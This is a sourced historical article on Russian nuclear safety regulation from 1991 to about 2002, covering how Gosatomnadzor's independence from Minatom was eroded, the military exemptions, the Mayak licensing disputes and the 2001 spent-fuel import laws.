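# Gosatomnadzor, Rostekhnadzor and Rosatom: nuclear safety oversight and the state nuclear corporation in Russia

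## Russia's nuclear bodies and the rule that promotion and safety be separated

Russia has separate state bodies for running its nuclear industry and for overseeing its safety. Rosatom, the State Atomic Energy Corporation, builds and operates reactors, sells them abroad, makes their fuel and runs the nuclear weapons complex. Rostekhnadzor, a federal service that also oversees ordinary industrial hazards, licenses and inspects civil nuclear sites for safety. In the 1990s, the Ministry for Atomic Energy, or Minatom, ran the industry, and Gosatomnadzor, which dealt only with nuclear and radiation safety, regulated it. The balance between the two sides has since shifted, and this has affected oversight. This history is mainly about Russia, but it is also relevant to other hazardous technologies whose main developer the state owns or favours, which may come to include artificial intelligence.

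| Period | Runs and promotes the industry | Regulates civil nuclear safety |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 to March 2004 | Minatom, a ministry | Gosatomnadzor, a separate regulator (from 1991) |
| March to May 2004 | Federal Atomic Energy Agency | Federal Nuclear Supervision Service |
| May 2004 to December 2007 | Federal Atomic Energy Agency | Rostekhnadzor, for nuclear and industrial safety together |
| Since the law of 1 December 2007 | Rosatom, a state corporation | Rostekhnadzor |

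Here, "Rosatom" means only the state corporation, although Russians also used the name for its predecessor, the Federal Atomic Energy Agency. A state corporation is a Russian legal form distinct from an ordinary company. Parliament creates each one by a separate statute, outside the ministries, and lets it own assets while exercising state powers.

Gosatomnadzor inherited its work from the Soviet nuclear inspectorate. According to the *Directory of RF Defense Related Agencies and Personnel* (2002), published by the US government monitoring service FBIS, it began on 30 July 1991 as a committee of the Russian republic for radiation safety, about five months before the Soviet Union ended. Nuclear safety was added to its title a month later. On 3 December it became a committee "under the President", and after two more title changes it took its lasting name on 12 November 1992. Yuri Vishnevsky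 became chairman in August 1991 and still held the post when the directory appeared in August 2002.

### What a nuclear regulator does

A nuclear regulator decides whether somebody else's reactor is safe enough to build and run. Article 7 of the Convention on Nuclear Safety, a treaty that states adopted in Vienna on 17 June 1994, sets out the work, as printed in the Centre for International Law's *1994 Convention on Nuclear Safety* (1994). Each state must set safety requirements, run a licensing system that bars anyone from operating a plant without a licence, inspect and assess plants for compliance, and enforce the rules, if necessary by suspending, modifying or revoking licences. Safety guide GSG-12 (2018) from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the intergovernmental body that writes nuclear safety standards, also lists emergency preparedness and public consultation among a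 regulator's core functions.

Under Article 9 of the treaty, the licence holder has prime responsibility for safety. It designs the pumps, trains the operators and writes the safety analysis. The regulator reads that analysis, sends inspectors to check whether the plant matches it, and judges whether the evidence is good enough. That judgement is worth little if the person making it has a stake in the outcome.

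An organisation that builds or sells reactors has a stake in decisions about their safety. Suppose an inspector finds doubtful welds a month before a reactor is due to start. Somebody must decide whether to cut them out, which may delay the start by half a year, or to accept an engineering argument that they will hold. For the builder, a delay means lost revenue, an angry government and perhaps a foreign customer who starts to question the design. If the builder also makes the safety decision, it can do so internally, and outsiders see only that the reactor started. Old plants raise the same difficulty. Article 6 of the Convention requires a state to plan the shutdown of an existing reactor that cannot be upgraded, but lets the timing take account of the country's energy needs and of social and economic effects. That discretion is reasonable, but it leaves a great deal to the judgment of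 whoever exercises it.

Minatom combined many interests in one organisation. *Russia's atomic tsar*, a 1990s Los Alamos National Laboratory report on the minister, Viktor Mikhailov, lists the ministry's duties as developing, producing and maintaining nuclear weapons, dismantling warheads, making weapons materials, running the whole weapons complex and paying its employees. The report also describes Mikhailov's determination to sell Iran commercial nuclear technology. Because he had to pay the ministry's employees and wanted to sell reactors, he had good reasons to dislike delays, whatever he thought about safety.

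A reactor builder's own interest in preventing accidents is a limited argument against a separate regulator. One bad accident could end its exports, but a severe accident is rare and may never come, while the builder faces budgets and deadlines every month. A more serious argument is that the builder employs most of the people who understand its reactors, so a regulator kept at a distance may know less than the engineers it supervises. The IAEA's GSG-12 acknowledges that a regulator's independence depends greatly on the competence of its staff, and that it needs enough expertise of its own to assess what applicants and outside advisers send it. The guide also recommends a frank and formal relationship with the industry, so engineers on both sides can still talk.

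### The rule in the treaty and in the IAEA standard

Article 8(1) of the Convention obliges each state party to establish or designate a regulatory body and to give it adequate authority, competence, money and staff. Under the separation rule in Article 8(2), each party must "take the appropriate steps to ensure an effective separation" between the regulator's functions and those of any other organisation "concerned with the promotion or utilization of nuclear energy".

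The word "utilization" extends the rule to the operators of power plants as well as the people who sell and advertise them. The rule requires a state to separate "functions", so it does not by itself settle where in government the regulator should sit, and two bodies may answer to the same prime minister. "Effective" is the only word that sets a standard, and the treaty's list of definitions does not include it. A government that separated the functions on paper but left the regulator powerless would have trouble showing that it had met the rule, though the text gives no measure of how much separation is enough.

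The rule also applies only to nuclear installations, which the Convention defines as land-based civil nuclear power plants and the storage and treatment facilities on the same site that serve them directly. It does not cover weapons plants, naval reactors or reprocessing works at separate sites, which make up a large part of Russia's nuclear sector. Other agreements fill some of the gap. GSG-12 lists a second convention, on spent fuel and radioactive waste, and codes of conduct for research reactors and radioactive sources as also affirming the need for an independent regulator, but none of these texts was written for warheads.

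Enforcement is mild. The preamble describes the treaty as an "incentive Convention". Each party reports on what it has done, and the others discuss the report at review meetings no more than three years apart. The treaty had 95 parties by April 2024, according to an IAEA (2024) booklet. Russia is one of them, and the IAEA's record of the conference that adopted the treaty lists it among the members of the Drafting Committee.

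The IAEA's version of the rule is Requirement 4 of GSR Part 1, its general standard on government and the regulation of safety. Under it, the government must ensure that the regulatory body is effectively independent in its safety-related decisions and functionally separate from entities whose responsibilities or interests could unduly influence them. A supporting paragraph, which the IAEA quotes in GSG-12, adds that the regulator must be "free from any pressures associated with political circumstances or economic conditions" and from pressure by government departments or licence holders. This is broader than Article 8 because it covers all facilities and activities that give rise to radiation risks, and pressure from any part of government, including those with no role in promoting nuclear power. However, an IAEA standard does not bind a state as a treaty does. It influences practice largely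 through peer reviews, above all the IRRS mission, in which foreign regulators visit at a government's request and compare its system with the standards.

### Legal, financial and practical independence

A regulator is never wholly independent. It works under the state's laws and with state funding, as the IAEA accepts in GSG-12, and it should answer to the government and the public for its performance. It still needs freedom in particular decisions. That freedom has several sources, and a regulator may have some of them without the others.

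Statutes determine a regulator's legal independence: whether it has its own power to refuse a licence or close a plant, whom it reports to, who appoints and dismisses its head, and whether a minister can overrule it. *Independence in Regulatory Decision Making* (2003), a report by the IAEA's nuclear safety advisory group, calls for putting the basic principles into law and then systematically managing how the regulator reaches its decisions.

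To make the regulator financially independent, GSG-12 recommends adequate and stable funding. Fees from licence applicants may contribute to the budget, but the regulator should not depend on the fines it imposes, because that would create a conflict of interest. The parts of government that develop, promote or operate nuclear technology should have no say over the regulator's budget, and the regulator should be able to decide how to divide its money among its tasks.

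A regulator is independent in practice if it can decide against the industry. This requires engineers who can find the weak point in a safety analysis, access to the sites, and leaders who expect to keep their jobs after an unwelcome decision. The OECD, the organisation of mostly wealthy market economies, studied regulators and found that over half placed no restrictions on where professional staff worked before or after their time in the agency. An inspector who hopes for a job at the plant next year may go easy on it without breaking the law. The OECD lists finance, leadership, staff behaviour and the political cycle among the ways undue influence can enter, and concludes that independence needs informal as well as formal elements.

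A regulator's independence in law may differ from its independence in practice. It may have extensive legal powers but a chairman whom the president can dismiss at any time. It may have secure funding but too few specialists, and so rely on the operator's calculations. An inspectorate with a weak legal position may still win arguments for years because ministers are reluctant to challenge its chief, though it loses that independence when the chief leaves. Nicic (2016), in *The Role of the International Atomic Energy Agency's Integrated Regulatory Review Service*, lists "de jure and de facto independence" among the subjects of IAEA review findings in countries new to nuclear power.

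Anyone with a translation of the law can check a regulator's legal position, and budgets give some evidence about its finances. Its independence in practice is harder to judge. The best signs are refusals, sanctions and shutdowns that hurt the industry, and what later happened to the people who ordered them. A shortage of such decisions proves little by itself, since the regulator could be timid or the plants well run.

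### Management and regulation in Law 170-FZ

Russia wrote its own version of the separation rule into Law 170-FZ, the federal law on the use of atomic energy, which the State Duma adopted on 20 October 1995. The law covers "state management" of atomic energy in one chapter and "state regulation of safety" in the next. The translation of the original text, Russian Federation (1995), renders the Russian word for management, *upravlenie*, as "State control". This can mislead English readers because "control" suggests supervision, whereas the managing bodies run the industry.

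Under Article 20 of that text, management includes carrying out the state's scientific, technical, investment and structural policy for atomic energy, guarding sites and materials, keeping the state's account of nuclear materials, and running programmes for radioactive waste. Under Articles 23 to 26, regulation includes approving safety rules, issuing licences, inspecting, and applying administrative penalties. Article 24 makes the regulating authorities independent of other state bodies and of organisations that work with atomic energy, and funds them from the federal budget. As written, these provisions meet the legal part of the international rule rather well.

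The 1995 text separates managing bodies from regulators less cleanly than the chapter headings suggest. Managing bodies also have safety duties. They devise and carry out safety measures in the organisations they administer, and they draft rules. That is sensible enough, since whoever runs a plant must look after its safety. The division lies in the power to decide, because only the regulators' list includes the powers to approve rules, bring them into force and issue licences.

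Three features of the 1995 law left the separation of promotion and safety open to change. Article 1 excludes activity connected with nuclear weapons and military reactors, so the guarantee of independence never applied to the weapons side of Minatom. The articles on management and regulation refer to agencies empowered by the president, or by the government on his instructions, without naming any, and Article 9 lets the government determine the functions, rights and duties of both managers and regulators. Moscow could therefore abolish or merge a regulator and keep the word "independent" in the law. Under Article 7, the president himself takes decisions on safety, which puts him at the head of both management and regulation.

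When parliament created Rosatom in December 2007, it amended the law to give the corporation a role in both managing atomic energy and regulating its safety. The Russian Federation's *Federal Law No.170 of 21 November 1995* (1995), in an unofficial translation with changes up to July 2013, lists Rosatom by name in Article 20 among the authorities that manage atomic energy. The amended Article 23 defines the state regulation of safety as an activity of "the relevant Federal authorities" and of the corporation. Article 24 still assigns that regulation to federal authorities independent of organisations in the industry.

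Funding is similarly mixed in the 2013 text. The federal budget still pays for the regulators, but under amendments to Article 26 the licence applicant pays for the expert safety assessment required before a licensing decision. The regulator organises the assessment, and its own technical support organisations must carry it out for facilities under its permanent oversight. This arrangement is compatible with the IAEA's advice on fees, but it makes the choice of experts important.

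In November 2011 parliament strengthened the principle of separation by passing Law 347. The law added to Article 2 that safety regulators are independent, in their decisions and the use of their powers, from the authorities that manage atomic energy, which by then included Rosatom by name. It also amended Article 23 but kept the exception to the principle by leaving Rosatom in that article.

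## Gosatomnadzor's powers and their limits, 1991 to 2000

Until parliament passed Law 170-FZ in late 1995, Gosatomnadzor's authority rested on directives from President Boris Yeltsin, not on statute. On 31 December 1991 he made it responsible for regulating the safe production and use of nuclear materials, nuclear energy and radioactive substances, for military as well as peaceful purposes, and he repeated the instruction in June 1992 and September 1993. Filonov (1996), in *Defense Ministry Oversees Itself*, stressed that the first directive allowed no exceptions. On paper, the regulator supervised power stations, warheads and submarine reactors. Because Yeltsin had granted these powers by directive, he could also withdraw them by directive, and he did so in 1995.

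Gosatomnadzor inherited its weak legal basis from the Soviet Union. Parthasarathy (1999), then secretary of India's nuclear regulator, interviewed Gosatomnadzor's chairman, Yuri Vishnevsky, in May 1999. Vishnevsky told him that the Soviet Union had set up a nuclear regulator only in 1984, thirty years after the country's first power reactor started, and had run it by party and government decree. The regulator gained the power to impose sanctions only after the Chernobyl accident of 1986, which Vishnevsky called "a blessing in disguise" for regulators.

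The biographical note to the Vienna interview confirms that Vishnevsky was appointed in 1991, though some accounts say 1992. He was an engineer by training, had spent most of his career at the Siberian Chemical Plant, and from 1985 headed the inspectors at the Balakovo nuclear power station. He also sat in the Russian parliament from 1990 to 1993 and helped to draft the atomic energy law. He held the post until 2003, when, Bellona reported, a deputy minister of Minatom replaced him.

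### Inspectors, experts and money

By 1999 Gosatomnadzor had just over 1,000 employees, four or five times as many as before Chernobyl. They worked from a Moscow headquarters and offices in seven regions, and covered uranium mining, fuel fabrication, reactors, reprocessing and waste. Each nuclear power station had five resident inspectors: a chief and four specialists in subjects such as radiation safety and instrumentation. Vishnevsky kept the licensing staff separate from the inspectors.

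He recruited no beginners, only people in mid-career from the industry. He said they came for a stable government job and a better retirement. This gave the regulator staff who knew how a plant ran in practice, but many of them were inspecting former colleagues.

For safety analysis, Gosatomnadzor had its own Scientific and Engineering Centre for Nuclear and Radiation Safety (SEC NRS), which hired outside specialists on contract. The agency also used the Kurchatov Institute, the Academy of Sciences and Minatom's own research institutes. Vishnevsky described giving a task to one institute and asking another to review the result, so that the two competed. This is a sensible way for a small agency to buy expertise it lacks, but in a country with one nuclear industry, both institutes may depend on Minatom for most of their work.

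The federal budget funded Gosatomnadzor, but by 1999 applicants were paying for the expert reviews. "All payments are made by the applicant," Vishnevsky said. He reported directly to the president, sent his findings to the government, and wrote to the ministry when a plant did not comply with his directives. He had access to the top of the state, but when a ministry refused to comply, he needed someone there to support him.

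### Yeltsin's order of July 1995

The Defence Ministry was the first to refuse oversight. To use its military mandate, Gosatomnadzor had set up a directorate for the safety of nuclear weapons under General Anatoly Tikhankin. He had served for 37 years in the Defence Ministry's 12th Chief Directorate, which looks after nuclear warheads, and in its units, and he staffed the new directorate with senior officers from the same background. According to Filonov, who had commanded a nuclear maintenance unit, the ministry blocked the directorate's work for years despite three presidential directives.

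On 26 July 1995 Yeltsin settled the matter in the Defence Ministry's favour. His directive 350-rp transferred oversight of the ministry's nuclear weapons and military reactors from Gosatomnadzor to the ministry itself.

Colonel-General Yevgeny Maslin, head of the 12th Chief Directorate, defended the change that December in the journal *Yaderny Kontrol*. This summary of his argument relies on Filonov's hostile reply in PIR Center's *Yaderny Kontrol Digest №1 1996* (1996). Maslin argued that the regulator's officials lacked the experience to judge weapons and wanted control without accepting responsibility. He thought Russia already had too many inspectors and should spend the money on modernising the arsenal instead. He said that American nuclear weapons had no supervisor from outside the responsible agency either. He saw no grounds for alarm, because a government commission under the prime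 minister, Viktor Chernomyrdin, dealt with all problems concerning the weapons.

Filonov had a good answer on experience, since Tikhankin's staff were Maslin's own former comrades. He compared the regulator's responsibility to that of the traffic police, whom nobody blames for a crash. He conceded that there were too many inspectors but concluded that the military ones should be cut. He did not deny the American precedent, but replied that some Russian officers in charge of warheads went unpaid for months and picked mushrooms to feed their families, while American officers did not. He also claimed that insiders had committed every known theft of radioactive material. He wrote that the president, by signing the directive, had deprived himself of reliable information about nuclear security in the armed forces.

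Filonov was not a neutral observer, since he wanted Yeltsin to move the warhead maintenance units to Minatom or to a new civilian agency. His case for civilian regulators did not come from hostility to the industry. His strongest argument was that the ministry had ignored three directives on outside inspection in the previous four years and was therefore unlikely to inspect itself strictly.

Minatom appears to have wanted the change as well. *Russian Military Violates Nuclear Safety by Shipping Damaged Fuel* (Sokova 2002) attributes the regulator's loss to pressure from both ministries. Minatom built the warheads and had its own reasons to keep inspectors away from them. Its minister, Viktor Mikhailov, was also gaining influence. Yeltsin had appointed him to the Security Council only weeks earlier, in a decree that a newspaper printed on 11 July, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Yeltsin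 Names Nuclear Power Minister to Security Council*. The timing suggests that Mikhailov may have asked for the directive, but does not prove it.

The Jamestown Foundation's *Russia's Nuclear Watchdog Worried* (1995) describes a news conference on 13 September at which Vishnevsky objected that Yeltsin had barred civilian inspectors from the military-industrial complex. He worried most about how the military stored and transported fuel for submarine reactors.

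One of his regional officials, Alexander Kanygin, a former colonel in the army's radioactive and biological warfare department, went further, writing in the newspaper *Izvestia* that military practice amounted to an "extreme radiation risk". Reeves, in *Russian forces 'ignoring nuclear risks'*, summarised his charges as poor training, poor protection of hazardous materials, and lost radioactive equipment that nobody looked for. Kanygin added that the directive let generals classify everything about such materials, even the roads they used to move waste. The Jamestown Foundation's *…Amid Concern Over Army's Role* also reports his argument that the army lacked the means of storage that Minatom had.

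### Where the military boundary ran

The new boundary was unclear. According to Filonov, the directive covered the Defence Ministry's weapons and reactors, while Vishnevsky understood it to extend into the defence industry. The military exclusion in Law 170-FZ, which Yeltsin signed that November, removed warhead production from the regulator's oversight, including at Minatom's own plants. The regulator could not inspect spent submarine fuel at naval bases, but it licensed the civil reprocessing plant that received the fuel.

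The hardest case was the shipyards, which were dismantling large numbers of nuclear submarines in the 1990s. Many of the yards belonged to the defence industry rather than the navy, so Gosatomnadzor's inspectors stayed on after 1995. Kudrik (1997), writing for the Norwegian environmental group Bellona, found the inspectors unsure of their authority. They suspended inspections at these yards after new licensing rules in July 1997 exempted military reactors. Anatoly Prokhorov, chief inspector at the Nerpa yard in the far north-west, said that Moscow had told him to recommend that the managers apply for licences anyway, although the regulator was no longer responsible for such licences. He expected an amendment to correct this. Kudrik doubted it, because the exclusion was in the law as well as the rules.

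The Defence Ministry then asked for power to license military nuclear installations itself. The Justice Ministry refused, saying that the military inspectors lacked competence. Maslin had made a similar criticism of the civilian inspectors. Law 170-FZ left military nuclear work to "other federal laws", but parliament had passed none. The military installations therefore operated without a licensing authority, under orders from the ministry that ran them.

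In May 1999 Vishnevsky still expected his agency to regain some of this authority. He told Parthasarathy that the Defence Ministry was handing submarine decommissioning to Minatom and that his agency would then supervise it. But later that year Vladimir Putin, then prime minister, signed Decree 1007, which removed the regulator's right to license the use of radioactive materials for defence, including transport and decommissioning. Alimov (2003), in *Revoked License Grinds Mayak to a Halt*, interprets the decree as ending the agency's role in dismantling submarines and apparently also its oversight of three reactors in Siberia that made weapons plutonium.

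A fuel shipment in May 2001 showed that Vishnevsky's fear of 1995 was well founded. Sokova recounts, from Vishnevsky's letter to a deputy prime minister, that a naval unit loaded damaged fuel assemblies into rail containers and sent them to the Mayak complex in the Urals without telling Mayak about the damage. When staff there opened the containers, some assemblies held only half their fuel. Bellona traced them to a submarine that had suffered a reactor accident in 1989 and whose fuel was highly enriched, at 21 per cent uranium-235. Investigators never found the missing material, but they concluded that it had disappeared at the shipping site, which civilian inspectors could not enter. Vishnevsky again asked for independent oversight of military sites, but Sokova thought he was unlikely to get it.

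### From temporary permits to licences

Gosatomnadzor's powers grew in the civil sector. In the early 1990s Russia had working reactors, fuel plants and laboratories but no law for licensing them. Closing them all until a law was passed was not an option, so the regulator issued temporary permits under its own rules. In November 1994, for instance, Gosatomnadzor (1994) issued an order setting out how it would grant such permits for nuclear exports and imports. The Justice Ministry registered the order in January 1995.

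The Russian government had planned a law on nuclear safety regulation. A decree of January 1995, which the Federation of American Scientists (1995) published in translation, set an October deadline for the draft and assigned it jointly to Gosatomnadzor, Minatom, the Defence Ministry and others. Bodies that Gosatomnadzor supervised would therefore have helped write the rules it worked under.

Law 170-FZ supplied the general legal basis, but the temporary permits continued for another twenty months while the government prepared the detailed procedure. Chernomyrdin approved the procedure on 14 July 1997 in Decree 865, the Government of the Russian Federation's *Положение о лицензировании деятельности в области использования атомной энергии* (Regulation on Licensing Activity in the Use of Atomic Energy, 1997). He allowed three months to bring existing rules into line with it.

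According to Kudrik, the government decree made Gosatomnadzor responsible for licensing every organisation that designed, built or ran nuclear installations, handled radioactive waste or did nuclear research. A licence lasted three years, so operators now had to reapply regularly with supporting evidence. The regulator could refuse a licence to an organisation that broke the safety rules, or revoke one it had already issued.

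### What happened when it said no

The best-documented refusal of the decade concerned Mayak, which made material for weapons and reprocessed spent fuel. Reprocessing dissolves the fuel to recover uranium and plutonium, and leaves a highly radioactive liquid. Mayak's licence required it to use an electric furnace to turn this liquid into glass, which is far easier to store safely.

The furnace started work in June 1991 with an expected life of three years. Gosatomnadzor last extended that life in June 1994 (Bellona 1997). The furnace ran until January 1997, two and a half years beyond its design life. The regulator suspended the reprocessing licence only when the furnace stopped, and Kudrik (1997) reported the suspension in May.

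By the autumn Mayak was reprocessing again on an "intermediate" licence, still without a furnace. Bellona published both accounts of the reversal. Alimov writes that Mayak submitted documents arguing that it could operate safely without a furnace. An unnamed Gosatomnadzor official told Kudrik (1998) that Minatom had forced the inspectors to give the licence back. Both may be true, since even under pressure the agency would need documents to justify its decision. In either case, the regulator dropped the condition on which it had based the suspension, and the replacement furnace did not start until October 2001. Mayak had still lost several months of work and had to argue its case in writing.

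The same official explained why such retreats were common. If inspectors followed the rules to the letter, he said, "we would have closed down all the nuclear facilities in Russia". A regulator in that position has to choose which violations to tolerate, and operators know that it does. In December 2002 Gosatomnadzor nonetheless refused to extend Mayak's licence, this time because Mayak was dumping liquid waste in open reservoirs.

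As another example of refusal, Vishnevsky told Parthasarathy that his agency would not license putting radioactive waste underground, which the industry had done before Russia had a regulator. He added that the agency required "additional justification" for the method's safety, which sounds more like a demand for evidence than an outright ban.

The regulator's demands achieved very little with the military. In its annual safety review for 1994, it called on the Defence Ministry to stop dumping radioactive waste at sea and to immediately improve much else, from the handling of spent fuel to the dismantling of submarines. Within months of the review's publication, Yeltsin had taken away the regulator's right to check on the ministry. Kanygin was still describing the same kind of negligence in his article early in 1996.

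Another agency, the State Committee on the Environment, also had trouble enforcing an order at Mayak. In March 1998 it ordered a halt to building work on a $250 million storage facility there because it doubted that the project complied with environmental law. Builders kept working past the deadline, and the committee's local representative threatened a fine of $270.

### Minatom's weight

Minatom was one of the largest bodies in the Russian state. Johnson (2000), in *The Russian Federation's Ministry of Atomic Energy*, reports that it had more than 150 subsidiary agencies, 556,000 scientists and engineers, and a budget of about $3 billion a year. It had more than 500 scientists and engineers for every employee of the regulator. The ministry's statute of April 1997, *On the Russian Federation Ministry of Atomic Energy* (Government of the Russian Federation, 1997), kept nuclear weapons and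 civil nuclear power under the same ministry. The ministry also oversaw ten closed cities, whose residents worked mainly for the weapons complex.

Minatom's minister had a seat in the cabinet and, from 1995, on the Security Council. Vishnevsky, the head of Gosatomnadzor, reported to the president but held no comparable rank, and Sokova blames his agency's weak place in the hierarchy for its failure to regain oversight of the military sites. Minatom's leaders also had political protection. Johnson believes Yeltsin's circle eased Mikhailov out in 1998 instead of dismissing him because he had so many supporters in parliament. His successor, Yevgeny Adamov, kept his post through the fall of four prime ministers.

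Minatom earned foreign money when the state was desperately short of it. Kudrik (1997) puts the ministry's 1996 exports at $2 billion, up 10 per cent on the year before, while energy consumers in Russia owed it almost $3 billion. According to Johnson, Minatom pursued foreign deals, including sales to countries that worried American officials, mainly to earn income outside the state budget. This income gave the government a reason to indulge the ministry, which would soon propose importing foreign spent fuel for a fee. It also gave Minatom influence over safety, because inspectors could demand new equipment, such as a cooling pump, but the ministry decided whether there was money to buy it. In 1996 Minatom spent $350 million on safety improvements at Russian power stations.

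Secrecy protected Minatom as well. In autumn 1995 Yeltsin signed an order widening the range of official secrets, much of it related to the ministry's work. Frontline's *Boris Yeltsin's new secrecy measures on nuclear material issues* describes the effect as a ban on discussing nuclear crime and theft, and its reporters found that officials avoided interviews. Researchers at the Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2008), who began studying the ministry in 1999, called it an "enigmatic black box". Even the regulator had trouble getting information about it. Vishnevsky sent monthly safety summaries to the news agencies and invited Greenpeace to discuss its complaints, partly because he learned things from the group's placards that he might not have learned through government channels.

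His best outside support came from foreign governments. The European Union paid for nuclear safety work in Russia on the condition that Gosatomnadzor be involved, and some of its programmes supported the agency directly. From 1999, according to Alimov, Minatom tried to take over the regulator's licensing powers. It gained some of these powers, for defence work, through Decree 1007, but a full transfer would have broken the commitments Russia had made in exchange for the aid.

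## The spent fuel dispute and the replacement of Gosatomnadzor's chairman, 2001 to 2003

In the late 1990s Minatom hoped to earn money by taking other countries' spent nuclear fuel. Storage pools at many foreign power stations were filling up, and the owners might pay well to have their fuel taken away. But Article 50 of Russia's 1991 law on environmental protection banned importing radioactive materials to store or bury. As Chuen explains in *Russian Spent Nuclear Fuel*, Minatom could import fuel for reprocessing, but a decree of July 1995 obliged it to return the resulting waste within thirty days. The only exceptions were old contracts with stations that the Soviet Union had helped to build. From 1999 the ministry lobbied parliament to change the law.

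### The plan and the laws of 2001

Minatom proposed to import 20,000 tonnes of spent fuel, more than the 15,000 tonnes Russia had accumulated from its own reactors. It expected to earn about $20 billion, over ten years according to Bleek's *Russian Duma Passes Bill Allowing Import of Spent Fuel*, or over twenty according to Kudrik's *Import of spent nuclear fuel to Russia* (2002). Customers would pay in advance, and Russia would store the fuel for at least forty years before reprocessing it.

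The ministry's main public argument was that the money would pay to clean up contaminated land, for which it said it had no funds. It promised about $7 billion for environmental and social programmes. According to Chuen, Minatom also told parliament that the income would pay for reprocessing Russia's own fuel, that natural uranium would largely run out within a century, and that foreign buyers of Russian reactors would want to send their fuel back. It added that keeping spent fuel in one country would make it harder for others to obtain weapons material.

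The figures varied with the audience. Kudrik's summary of Minatom's estimate put the cost of handling the fuel at $10.5 billion, with about $7 billion going to the federal budget and $3.3 billion to taxes. Supporters of the bills instead allocated $7 billion to the environment, $3.5 billion to the budget, $2.5 billion to renovating nuclear enterprises and $7 billion to new storage and reprocessing technology. These sums add up to the full $20 billion, leaving nothing for handling the fuel unless the technology money was meant to cover it.

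Critics also doubted that the clean-up money would reach the contaminated sites. An American-led group, the Nonproliferation Trust, proposed to hold the earnings outside Russia and spend them on clean-up, security for nuclear materials and jobs for nuclear workers. Minatom signed a memorandum with the trust in May 1999. Members of parliament's environment committee disliked putting the money beyond the Russian government's control, and parliament left the spending under Russian control.

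The State Duma, the lower house, passed three bills on 6 June 2001. According to Interfax's *Russian Duma Approves Nuclear Fuel Import Bills on Third Reading*, the amendment to Article 50 received 243 votes, with 125 against. The bills bypassed the upper house and went to President Vladimir Putin, who signed them on 10 July. The first allowed imports of spent fuel for temporary storage or reprocessing by distinguishing it from radioactive waste. The second amended Law 170-FZ so that Russia could lease fresh fuel to foreign stations and take it back after use. The third set up the clean-up programmes, but Kudrik thought its wording too loose to bind the ministry.

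The amended Article 50 required an import project to pass an environmental review and its backers to show that it would reduce the overall risk from radiation. Putin also announced a commission, led by the Nobel laureate physicist Zhores Alferov, to supervise imports. According to the Arms Control Association's *Putin Approves Spent-Fuel Import Legislation*, he sent parliament a bill requiring the commission's approval for every import. Kudrik reported in December 2002 that the commission had not yet met.

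Opinion polls put opposition to the plan at around 90 per cent. In 2000 opponents collected more than 2.5 million signatures for a referendum, which needed two million. Officials rejected about 800,000 signatures, many for faults such as a wrongly abbreviated street name, and the courts upheld the decision.

### Vishnevsky's objections and his power to block imports

Vishnevsky attacked the plan more openly than any other senior official. Kudrik (2000) reported that he told the newspaper *Segodnya*, "Do not believe a single word Adamov says," referring to the minister, Yevgeny Adamov. Adamov lost his post at the end of March 2001, and Vishnevsky then held a press conference to rebut him. According to Bellona, Vishnevsky said that a third of the income would go to tax, another third would go to running the storage facilities, and somebody would steal part of the rest. His figures differ from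 Minatom's own estimate, in which handling the fuel took half the income, and his claim about theft was a prediction.

Vishnevsky's technical objections were stronger. Minatom called spent fuel a resource because of the uranium left in it. He replied that a kilogram of recovered uranium would cost about $1,000, compared with $18 for newly mined uranium. He also said Russia had no proper place to store foreign fuel. According to Chuen, he faulted the ministry's study for misjudging the transport problems, relying on containers that fell short of international standards, and treating the Mayak reprocessing plant as a suitable storage site.

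His first deputy, Alexander Dmitriev, later described these limits more fully in *Current Status of Government Regulation*, a paper on spent fuel imports (Dmitriev, 2005). He wrote that Mayak's equipment was worn out after 25 years and that the storage pool at the other site, Zheleznogorsk in Siberia, was already 57 per cent full. If foreign fuel took up the remaining space, Russian power stations might have nowhere to send their own fuel and have to stop. Neither site had equipment to unload casks of fuel from Western reactor types. Imports from Soviet-built stations came to no more than 200 tonnes a year, and at that rate it would take a century to import 20,000 tonnes.

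At a parliamentary hearing on 9 April 2001, Vishnevsky proposed allowing imports only of spent fuel that Russia had manufactured. This would have kept the existing trade with Soviet-built stations and supported Russian fuel makers, but parliament passed the wider law.

Once the law was in force, Gosatomnadzor's chairman could not refuse imports on principle. Minatom decided how much fuel a site would receive, after consulting environmental agencies and local governments. But the chairman could stop a particular plant or shipment on safety grounds, because every import needed Gosatomnadzor's permits, its inspectors checked the papers for the casks before each train left, and both receiving sites needed its operating licences. In December 2002 he refused to extend Mayak's licence because of its waste dumping, which closed the only working reprocessing plant in the country. Minatom promised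 to look for other ways to dispose of the waste, and Mayak had its licence back within about three months.

### The contest over licensing powers

Minatom also tried to take over licensing. According to Alimov (2002), it reasoned that the federal body responsible for creating and running the nuclear system should also hold most of the powers of control over it. This would have undone the separation that Article 8 of the Convention on Nuclear Safety requires.

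Minatom made its first gains in defence work. Gosatomnadzor had lost its military oversight in 1995 and its defence licensing in 1999, and a government decree of 20 June 2000 gave Minatom the right to license its own defence-related work. Kudrik's 2000 report describes two disputes that the decree settled in the ministry's favour. In 1999 the regulator refused to license two old plutonium-producing reactors at Seversk in Siberia, but they kept running. In spring 2000 it stripped the Izhora plant near St Petersburg of its licence to make spent fuel casks because it found faults in the design. Izhora began serial production after the decree.

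In November 2000 the Duma was preparing to consider an amendment to Law 170-FZ that would move civil licensing to Minatom as well. Its author, Robert Nigmatulin, was the brother of a deputy nuclear minister, Bulat Nigmatulin. Kudrik reported that experts thought the amendment almost certain to pass and that environmental groups seemed to be the regulator's only allies.

Nikiforov (2001) reports that in December 2000 nuclear safety experts from the G-7 wrote to the Russian government to say that the amendment would violate a 1996 treaty on separating such functions, evidently the Convention, which came into force in 1996. Russia rejected the complaint and said that the amendment would confirm the priority of safety. In 2001 Nigmatulin and three other deputies presented a bill with the same aim as the amendment. By April 2002 two of the four had withdrawn their signatures and the cabinet had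 given a negative opinion. Gosatomnadzor expected the bill to fail in a Duma committee that May. The agency was still uneasy because the government had begun to consider a new statute for it, and the agency's spokesman could not say whether this would widen or narrow its authority.

Gosatomnadzor still controlled civil licensing when Vishnevsky left. Foreign pressure probably helped it keep that role, since European aid depended on the regulator's involvement. Minatom's position was also less secure than it looked. Digges (2002) describes an anonymous paper, delivered to Putin in July 2002, that proposed abolishing the ministry and making importers return the waste from reprocessing to its country of origin.

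### Inspections, fines and guards

The regulator used its remaining powers often. According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Russia Nuclear Power Development Chronology*, Vishnevsky reported that the agency carried out 11,449 inspections and issued 12,294 citations for violations in 2002. It suspended 47 licences, up from 29 the year before, and withdrew two, down from nine. Losing a licence was the only sanction a large plant had reason to fear, because the fines were tiny. The agency fined 44 officials a total of about $1,800, or roughly $41 each, and 13 organisations a total of about $13,300.

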